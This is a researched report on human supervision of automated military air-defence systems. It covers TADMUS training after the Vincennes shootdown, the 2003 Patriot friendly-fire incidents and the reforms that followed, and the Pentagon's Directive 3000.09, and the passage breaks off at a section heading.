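Team Dimensional Training was a method for teaching crews to correct their own mistakes. It began with a half-hour workshop and continued in the simulator. After an exercise, the instructor went over what had happened and then asked the crew to discuss four aspects of their teamwork: exchanging information, speaking clearly, supporting each other, and leadership. For each one, crew members had to recall particular moments when they had done well or badly and agree on what to change. In the next exercise, the captain led the briefing and the discussion with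 little help from the instructor, and so practised getting subordinates to point out errors. Johnston and colleagues describe the method as validated in earlier research but give no figure for its effect.

### Practice in doubting an explanation

Cohen and colleagues tried to teach officers to question their conclusions. They based their course on interviews about nine incidents in which officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. A trainee who suspects an attack first builds the story that would have to be true: why the country would attack, why it would choose this ship and type of aircraft, and how the pilot found the target. The trainee then tests the story against the evidence, considers how many doubtful assumptions it needs, and plans for the possibility that it is wrong.

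To prevent trainees from stopping too soon, the instructor tells them that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be false. They must then find another explanation for the same evidence. When they do, the instructor says that this one is also false, and they look for a third.

One of the interviews gives an example of this reasoning. A low, slow aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran without answering IFF. Everything except its speed suggested an attack, so the air-warfare officer tried to think why an attacker would fly slowly. The pilot might have been searching for the ship by eye, but then he would not have flown in a straight line. He might have already known the ship's position, but he was not heading directly for it. He might have been searching by radar, but the ship detected no radar signals. The remaining explanation was that he meant to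 fire blind, which the officer thought unlikely. The officer held fire and pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft, whose pilot immediately switched on the transponder, which gave a friendly reply. Rogers had tried the same test on the Iranian airliner, but it had no effect.

Officers do not always have time for this. Cohen and colleagues taught them to act at once unless the risk of delay was acceptable, a mistake would be serious and the situation was unusual. The researchers observed that less experienced officers tended to stop thinking as soon as their ship came within the official range of the other side's weapons. More experienced officers asked at what range this particular enemy had fired in the past, which gave them more time.

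Cohen and colleagues tested the course twice. At the surface warfare school in Newport, 40 officers received 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, 35 officers, about half of them from the Navy, had longer training, but there was no comparison group. Before and after the course, each officer followed a simulated scenario that stopped three times for written questions. Officers had to say what they thought a particular aircraft was doing, which evidence conflicted with that view, what else might explain the aircraft's behaviour and what they would do next.

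In Newport the trained officers improved on all the skills measured, although some of the gains were too small to be statistically significant. In Monterey all the gains were significant, but some of them may have come from taking the test a second time. The Newport results are therefore the better evidence. In both tests, officers were asked directly for conflicting evidence and given a pause to find it. The results show that officers can learn to doubt a first explanation when someone prompts them. The experiments did not test whether officers would do so unprompted, with an aircraft three minutes away.

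In a later Army experiment, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found that training similar to the course did not reduce officers' confidence in their assessments (*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*). This finding bears on the possible objection that the course could make officers hesitate.

### A new display for the captain

The programme's other main product was a prototype decision-support system, software that organises data while a person decides. It was for the captain and the tactical action officer. The designers distinguished displays that tell users what to do from displays that show them the state of affairs, and mostly chose to do the latter. They also kept the raw data available, because officers had said they wanted to see it before deciding to fire. The prototype had six parts:

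| Part | What it showed | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Labelled data on the selected aircraft, with the system's own assessment of it as a threat or not | Figures that were hard to read quickly |
| Track history | A graph of the aircraft's past height and distance, with its speed and course and the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Having to remember old figures to notice a climb or descent |
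| Response manager | A bar for each planned action, showing the distances at which it would be useful, coloured to show whether the crew had done it | Forgotten warnings and defensive measures |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the assessment, and the assumptions it required | Clinging to a first explanation |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing whether the aircraft's data fitted a typical threat | Misjudging what kind of aircraft it was |
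| Priority list and alerts | The contacts that needed attention, in order of urgency | Overlooking one aircraft while watching another |

The track history addressed the altitude problem on the Vincennes, because it would have shown the airliner's climb as a rising line. A revised version added an arrow to show whether altitude was rising, level or falling, much like the indicator Admiral Crowe had requested in 1988.

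The assessment in the track summary carried some risk of automation bias, because an officer in a hurry could accept the word "threat" without looking at the evidence shown elsewhere on the display. The designers hoped that listing the counter-evidence would prevent this. Morrison and colleagues do not report what officers did when the system's assessment was wrong.

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight experienced teams. Each team went through four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order between teams so that practice would not favour either arrangement. At set times they asked the captain and tactical action officer which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

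Officers using the prototype identified significantly more of the important tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not near the end, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft were obvious by then. These officers were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time, but the prototype made no difference to how often they warned aircraft or pointed fire-control radar at them.

Teams with the prototype also exchanged fewer messages about sensor data, presumably because they could read the data themselves. This difference was only just statistically significant (*t*(15) = 2.16, where *t* is the average difference divided by its standard error, and the usual threshold for that number of observations is 2.13). The share of messages about the most important tracks hardly changed (*t*(15) = 0.96).

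The officers liked the prototype. They rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and were looking at it in 66 per cent of the researchers' one-minute checks. They mostly used the track summary, track history and response manager, which gave quick answers. They spent less time on the basis for assessment, the part intended to make them reconsider. The coloured squares were unpopular, and the designers dropped them.

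These results are fairly good evidence that the prototype helped officers notice threats and defend the ship, but much weaker evidence that it would have prevented the Vincennes shootdown. Morrison and colleagues did not report whether teams with the prototype fired at fewer harmless aircraft. The officers thought the list of evidence would help them avoid such mistakes, but the experiment did not measure whether it did. More timely defensive action would have helped the Stark, but it could have been harmful on a ship whose crew had misidentified an airliner.

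The scoring of defensive actions also has a weakness. Morrison and colleagues used a modified form of an index for rating air-defence teams. Johnston and colleagues, who used the index later, called it a "major challenge" to get raters to agree on scores, and had to redesign the index and retrain the raters.

### What reached the fleet

Of the programme's products, the self-correction training was most clearly on its way to ships by 1999. A separate research programme had adapted it for shipboard instructors. Serving officers at the Newport school had been taught several other methods, but only in experiments.

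The display was still a prototype. Ten years after the shootdown, *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) examined how easy it was to use. In the last experiment by Johnston and colleagues, the display ran beside the simulator without exchanging data with it, and role players had to explain away any differences between the two. On a warship, it would need a live connection to the ship's sensors and weapons.

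That last experiment was meant to compare eight teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. Four teams had completed it by June 1999. The design could show whether the combination worked, but not whether an improvement came from the display, the training or the extra day that the trained teams spent on the course. Data from five earlier teams that had used the display without the training might help to separate the two, but Johnston and colleagues had run those sessions mainly to refine their procedure.

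Simulator results are most trustworthy for questions about reading and remembering. An officer in a simulator who cannot tell from a row of figures whether an aircraft is climbing will probably do no better in combat, and a graph should help in both settings. Results about judgment are less secure. The officers in the simulator were in no danger and did not have to cope with a jammed gun or books falling off the consoles. They also met far more suspicious contacts than they would at sea. Each 25-minute scenario in the test of six pairs had 11 to 14 contacts of interest, whereas all the US ships in the Gulf together issued only about five challenges a day in the month before the Vincennes shootdown. A crew that expects a threat every few minutes may judge an ambiguous aircraft differently from one that has seen only airliners for weeks.

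In the early trials, poor support from the rest of the crew had misled some experienced captains and tactical action officers. To make the later comparisons fair, the researchers filled the other four stations with naval personnel whom they had trained to a set standard. These included the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator, whose counterparts on the Vincennes had wrongly reported an F-14 and a descent. The change therefore removed one of the main sources of error on the Vincennes. The test of six pairs showed how senior officers coped with ambiguous aircraft when their subordinates were competent, but not how they would cope with a confident false report.

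### Accidents with Phalanx and Sea Sparrow

TADMUS was about officers who had a few minutes to judge an unidentified aircraft. Other accidents of the period, three of them involving the Phalanx gun, happened in different ways.

On 10 October 1989 the US amphibious ship El Paso was practising with its Phalanx gun against a drone off the east coast of the United States. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. The gun still classed the drone as a threat after destroying it, and the crew had left the gun free to fire with another ship behind the target.

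On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses a missile's radar. A few miles away, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in an automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The gun could not tell a friendly ship's decoy from a missile. The Jarrett's crew could have prevented this only by restricting the gun before it fired, during a missile attack in which they might have needed it.

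In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US A-6 aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx gun fired at the aircraft instead of the target behind it. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the officer in charge had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range. Phalanx selects targets by their movement and does not query IFF, so a friendly code could not have protected the aircraft. Its safety depended on a person checking that the area was clear before releasing the gun, and that check failed.

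The remedies for such accidents are rules about when to switch the gun to automatic and what must be clear of its line of fire first. Giving the captain a better view of the situation would have made little difference once the gun had started to fire.

The accident on the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga involved a breakdown in communication between people. On the night of 1 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Aegean, officers woke the crew of the ship's Sea Sparrow missiles for a surprise drill, a simulated attack on ships playing the enemy. They did not tell everyone it was a drill. A US appeals court described what followed in a 1997 ruling that rejected a suit by Turkish sailors. An operator gave the order to "arm and tune", which the missile crew understood as an instruction to prepare for a real launch. The officers supervising the drill did not know the order had this meaning.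 The man at the firing console asked twice whether the launch was real, and the officers did not clear up the confusion. Two missiles hit the Turkish destroyer Muavenet and killed five people, including its captain.

The failure occurred in the authorisation to fire. A person in the loop approved the launch, but the people giving the orders and the people carrying them out disagreed about what the orders meant. TADMUS came closest to addressing this problem in its work on teamwork, which taught crews to speak clearly and to question vague orders. On the Saratoga, however, the operator questioned the order, and his officers failed to give him a clear answer.

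## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 and the Army's response

In April 2003 an order from a US Army officer in Iraq led to the third friendly-fire incident in eleven days involving the Army's Patriot missile system. The order went wrong much as "arm and tune" had on the Saratoga, except that this one set off an automatic system.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted up to 40 US Patriot fire units and 22 from four allied nations in the invasion of Iraq. Their task was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range missiles that Iraq was firing at Kuwait. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. Both allied aircraft that they shot down had appeared on their screens as missiles.

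*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three in each Patriot battery's control station. An officer and an assistant supervise the automation, and the third soldier runs communications. A battalion center coordinates several batteries. Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, or in automatic mode, with the operator on the loop, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' work on air defence systems.

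### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

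A British board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence published its findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The board found that Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

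The computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, so the crew's IFF query relied on the same evidence and was not an independent check on the computer's answer.

The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground engineers had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before the flight and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure would probably have stopped the aircraft from answering in either mode.

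The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. That was enough time to wait, and if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds for the same decision. The board's figure is safer to use because it came from a detailed reconstruction, while Hawley mentions his in passing.

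The system's operating mode is less clear. The board describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests a person approved the shot. Hawley's later account implies automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic". In either mode, the crew could have held fire or stopped the engagement.

US Central Command published a shorter explanation. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators blamed the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria and the crew's training.

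### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a US Air Force F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing.

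How Patriot had classified the F-16 is uncertain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a brief item on a military news site, reports that the crew had left the radar and launcher on automatic while sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. The item cites no source, so it is weak evidence. If the account is true, the crew saw nothing and had no chance to decide, and only the pilot made a judgment.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

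On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier passed near Karbala. According to Central Command's account, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion center, where the staff designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Two Patriot missiles then destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

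The two reports were weaker confirmation than they seemed because both came from the same type of radar running the same kind of software, so whatever caused a false report from one battery could easily cause one from the other.

According to Hawley's 2017 account, commanders wanted a second look before any shot once the Tornado had been lost. They left the system in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. When the reports came in, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion center, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

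This helps explain an odd passage in Central Command's summary, quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC report. According to the summary, the center ordered the battery "to launch status", two interceptors were launched, and "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". The Post's version, in which the center ordered the launch itself, misses the distinction between ordering launch status and ordering a launch, which was central to the accident.

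The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command's investigators concluded that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. In 2017 he described a false track, caused by electromagnetic interference, with no object behind it. By his account, the interceptor's own seeker switched on near the expected target and found the F/A-18 instead. If the 2017 version is right, better rules for telling aircraft from missiles would not have saved White. The system would have needed to filter out the interference or require confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

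The exact time the operators had is unclear. The second report came seconds after the first, and crews have to decide about ballistic missiles very quickly. White saw the missiles launch and had less than 10 seconds to evade them, according to his father.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley objected that the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

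### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against allied aircraft, so Hawley put the share of mistaken engagements at 18 per cent. This excludes the F-16 incident, in which the battery did not fire. Central Command officials had earlier credited Patriot with intercepting at least ten Iraqi missiles, according to NBC News Clone, but a count of ten would reduce the share only to 17 per cent. The percentage is a rough guide because there were so few engagements. With one mistake fewer, it would have been 10 per cent.

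The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot units mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties. As in the first section's worked example, real targets were so scarce that even this very low error rate made almost one engagement in five a mistake. With the same traffic and the same nine missiles, limiting mistakes to one in 100 engagements would have required an error rate of no more than about one in 450,000 sorties.

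Sorties are only a rough measure, since some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. Still, the calculation shows why the operating method did not suit the war in Iraq, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Army had taught operators to trust the software, as they would need to under a heavy missile attack.

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence, its main role, a substantial success. It judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Any change that made crews slower to fire at aircraft might also make them slower to fire at missiles.

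### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The decline in attention during long periods of monitoring, known as vigilance decrement, was partly to blame, but Hawley's team traced the problem to decisions the Army and its contractors had made over 25 years.

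A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

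That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud missiles were too fast for operators to handle each step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and the Army came out of the war proud of the system and inclined to trust it. The basis for that confidence was weak. According to NBC News Clone, Congress's auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds.

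As engineers added automation, the operators became monitors. Hawley calls this process "undisciplined automation", and his criticism of it is close to Bainbridge's. He found that in Patriot's case nobody had paid much attention to which tasks the automation left to people, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully correct the problem in later software, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. Patriot units had a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. The British board used almost the same words to describe the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

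That training consisted mostly of drills in fixed sequences, much like those for setting up the equipment. A unit that performed them correctly counted as ready for combat. The Army's inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in the key posts. Hawley argues that automation bias was the natural result by the time the war began, and that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had taught them to do.

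Hawley had some stake in this conclusion, since he had warned the Army about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper and nobody had acted on it. But he also criticized his own profession in his 2007 report, finding that the specialists responsible for fitting Patriot to its users had kept checking controls and displays while the operators' work changed. The British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and training.

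The diagnosis cannot show how much each cause contributed. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado from being classified as a missile, however badly the Army had trained the crew. The Defense Science Board put Mode 4 first among the shortfalls it identified. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

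### Why a person in the loop may not have control

The Defense Science Board proposed more operator involvement and control. Hawley agreed with the aim, but argued that giving a person the final decision does not achieve it. For about 20 years, he writes, air and missile defence systems had been required to have "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users would say they met the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

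The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute in which they could have decided not to fire, but they lacked the knowledge that Bode and Watts say a supervisor needs. Their only check was an IFF query, which got no reply, and their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and done little to prepare them for false alarms, so they had almost no reason to hold fire.

An operator also needs ways to intervene partway through an engagement. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it was mostly all or nothing, with few points where a person could influence an engagement. Keeping the launchers on standby was an attempt to create such a point. It worked as a physical barrier, since the system did not fire until a person acted. But the tactical director did not understand, when he acted, that he was removing the last barrier, and the system fired.

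Hawley became less sure over time that better training would be enough. In 2017 he wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system, given the limits of human monitoring. He thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision.

If that is right, it is also a reason not to rely on human approval as the main safeguard. Hawley still considered automation necessary against large missile attacks, and he warned that operators who trust it too little can also fail. He wanted crews to learn from experience where the system was reliable and where it needed watching. He also wanted the Army to test how people and equipment worked together early enough to change the design.

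### Changes to firing authority, software and training

The fastest and most drastic change came during the war. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Getting that permission usually takes too long against a ballistic missile. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in the war, but it did not fire again, and Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that it needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots in 2017.

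The British made smaller changes to their aircraft. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that all aircrews check their IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the IFF could fail. These measures addressed a hidden fault that the Patriot crew could not have known about. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

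The Army gave operators a better way to hold fire, a control called Weapon Safe (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It replaced the improvised use of standby and requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so an officer can prepare the launchers without also releasing a shot. Of all the changes, this one most directly addresses the cause of the F/A-18 accident.

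To give the people making engagement decisions a better view, the Army also added a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion's command post. Army air defenders had accepted that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements on their own. A new software version, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq.

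From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit train for the test of the new software and center. The soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the required standard. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Because the soldiers were poorly prepared, nobody could tell from the results how well the new center would work with a competent crew. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software to units nevertheless reported, in Hawley's paraphrase, that all was well.

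Training became somewhat harder but not much longer. Instructors added scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team and the air defence school also tested deliberate practice, in which experts coach trainees through difficult cases. The trial, with soldiers from a serving Patriot unit, went well. Units could then buy the extra simulators, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Certification had been a weak point before the war, when training aimed mainly to qualify crews for the duty roster. In 2017 Hawley judged that the Army had only partly corrected the reliance on drills.

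Tests continued to find the same problem. DOT&E's *Patriot*, a fiscal 2013 report by the Pentagon's operational testing office, covers a trial of a later software version, Build 7, from May 2012 to January 2013. The office concluded that training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements, as it had been in the two previous trials. The Army had also moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy.

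The office noted that the Army had dealt with 14 of its 21 earlier recommendations. Two of the seven still open concerned the conditions that had led a crew to mistake a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile in 2003, ten years earlier. The Army had yet to fly a test against an anti-radiation missile target to check its models, or to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft.

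The Defense Science Board had also hoped that by about 2015 Patriot would merge into a successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System, whose radars would cover every direction and share data with other forces. But the Pentagon decided not to field it and ended US involvement in its development in 2013.

The Army turned instead to the Integrated Battle Command System, part of a programme to join Patriot to other radars and missiles in one network. Tracks from other sensors could give an isolated crew, like the one that shot down the Tornado, the independent evidence it lacked. A network would help less in a case like the F/A-18, where a false report spread from one battery to the battalion center and gained credibility when another battery agreed. The benefit depends on whether operators can see which sensors support a track and whether those sensors could share an error.

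### The position in 2017 and after

Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had never fully corrected many of Patriot's original deficiencies. He credited the Army with adding oversight to firing decisions and with accepting that the system could be wrong, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. But training courses were not substantially longer, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

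Hawley put much of the blame on the way the Army moves its people, which did not keep operators in the job long enough to become proficient. In 2011 he had written that even journeyman skill takes several years of full-time work, and that two wars, routine moves and the personnel system all kept Patriot units in turmoil. The testing office's finding about transferred operators supports him, although it predates his 2017 paper. It also shows that pressure to fill deploying units can take experienced operators from other units, a cause Hawley did not single out in 2017.

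In a later Army-sponsored study, Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems of supervising the system by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, with an average of 6.9. Losing track of which mode the system is in, the kind of error behind the F/A-18 shootdown, averaged 4.3. Automation bias averaged 3.0, the second lowest.

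The first result fits Hawley's diagnosis. The low score for automation bias could mean either that the Army's effort to teach scepticism had worked or that people who trust a system too much do not notice that they do. The warrant officers who specialise in Patriot's technical side worried about automation bias more than other soldiers did, which points towards the second explanation, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. The study also measured opinions, not performance. Operators still had far less experience with Patriot than their trainers did: the 15 interviewed averaged 2.9 years, against 13 years for the trainers.

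### Patriot and Aegis compared

The Navy had been supervising a similarly automated system, Aegis, for as long as the Army had been supervising Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the two systems as a case study of how an organisation's training, processes and policies affect automation bias. Its first lesson is that organisations can use the same technologies in very different ways.

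| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | Two operators in a control station, linked to a battalion center | A team of officers and specialists in a ship's combat information center |
| How people adjust the automation | Mostly by switching between two modes | By choosing modes and writing doctrine statements for particular kinds of track |
| Usual restraint on firing | Little at first; launchers on standby after the Tornado | Operator's permission required in normal peacetime use |
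| Error in the best-known accident | People accepted a wrong classification by the machine | People disregarded correct data from the machine |

The comparison with Aegis supports part of Hawley's case, namely that a military service can encourage or discourage automation bias, which is not a fixed property of a machine. The Army seems to have agreed when it modelled its Fire Coordination Center on the Aegis arrangement. Aegis doctrine statements also give people more of the intermediate control that Hawley found missing from Patriot, although people have to exercise that control in advance.

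But the two services had different jobs. Patriot's main targets in Iraq were ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond, and its batteries were spread across a battlefield with poor communications, whereas a cruiser has its sensors, weapons and decision-makers in one hull. These conditions may explain some of the apparent difference in culture, and a Navy crew in the position of the battery that shot down the Tornado might also have fired.

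The accident record does not show that the Navy's way is safer, either. Telling Patriot operators to be more sceptical was sensible, but the same advice would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who might have held fire if they had trusted Aegis more. Both crews needed to know which of their system's outputs were reliable. Aegis was reliable on altitude but not on aircraft type, and Patriot's classifications of missiles were less certain than the symbols on the screen made them appear.

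The later Aegis record further weakens the contrast with Patriot. After the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets in December 2024, investigators found poor situational awareness and a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Hawley had described similar problems with awareness and training in Patriot units. A service's habits can make good supervision more likely, but only while it keeps its crews trained and its equipment working.

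## Rules on human judgment over weapons, 2012 to 2026

After the shootdowns of 2003, the Army revised its rules for Patriot, while the Navy kept its own for Aegis. In November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy for all automated weapons. The Pentagon replaced it with a new version in January 2023, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another revision.

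The Department of Defense wrote the directive largely to prevent accidents, although public debate treats it mainly as a limit on "killer robots". One of its stated purposes was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less serious. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, as in both Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The glossary lists human error and failures of human-machine interaction among the possible causes, along with jamming, decoys and software faults.

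### The 2012 directive

The best-known rule in the directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels". Because the rule includes commanders, an officer may satisfy it hours before a shot by choosing where, when and against what the weapon may operate.

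The other requirements are more concrete. Trained operators must have controls they can readily understand, traceable feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and check after each change that its safety features still work. The armed services must certify that operators have learned what the system can and cannot do. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended, or stop or request further instructions. The Phalanx gun on the El Paso would have failed this requirement in 1989, when it kept firing at a drone it had already destroyed.

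These rules cover much of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003, including the misunderstood order to ready the launchers and the training by fixed drills.

The directive also required two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a weapon before formal development and again before it entered service. At the first review they checked the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second they checked that the controls, doctrine and training had worked in practice. If there was an urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

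Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator selects their targets. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming, are also exempt. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship or vehicle, or an occupied base, against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. These supervised weapons may not select people as targets.

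A Phalanx gun in automatic mode falls under the third exemption. It is an autonomous weapon because it selects targets and fires by itself, but it defends a ship with sailors aboard, an approaching missile leaves them seconds to respond, and an operator can stop the gun. It therefore goes through ordinary procurement, though the rules on controls, testing and training still apply.

The Pentagon's strictest check therefore does not apply to the types of weapon involved in most of the accidents described so far. The exemption covers Phalanx, the automatic modes of Aegis, and Patriot when it defends a base. The reasoning is understandable, because the armed forces had decades of experience with these systems and a senior review is most useful for something new. But that experience included crews shooting down friendly aircraft. The safety of the older weapons depends on whether the services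 follow the rules on training and testing. Twelve years after Carter signed the directive, the Gettysburg attacked US jets, and investigators found that rushed training was behind the attack.

### No requirement for a human in the loop

Both versions of the directive allow autonomous weapons and set out how to get one approved. Neither version requires a human in the loop or uses that phrase, although many people believe that the directive requires one.

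A Pentagon official has repeated the mistake. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS news article of June 2026, quotes the official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. The claim is also wrong about practice, unless "in the loop" covers any human role, because crews have used Phalanx and Patriot in modes that fire unless someone stops them.

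Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapons for attack, and says there are no known reports that it has deployed one. The Pentagon has never directly said so, according to Just Security. The directive leaves the decision on authorisation to the senior reviewers.

An armed force can also choose to keep a person in the loop when the weapon does not need one. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole attack by itself, as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to attack or abort. An order could remove that step without changing the drone, though under the directive the Pentagon would then have to review it as an autonomous weapon.

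### What changed in 2023

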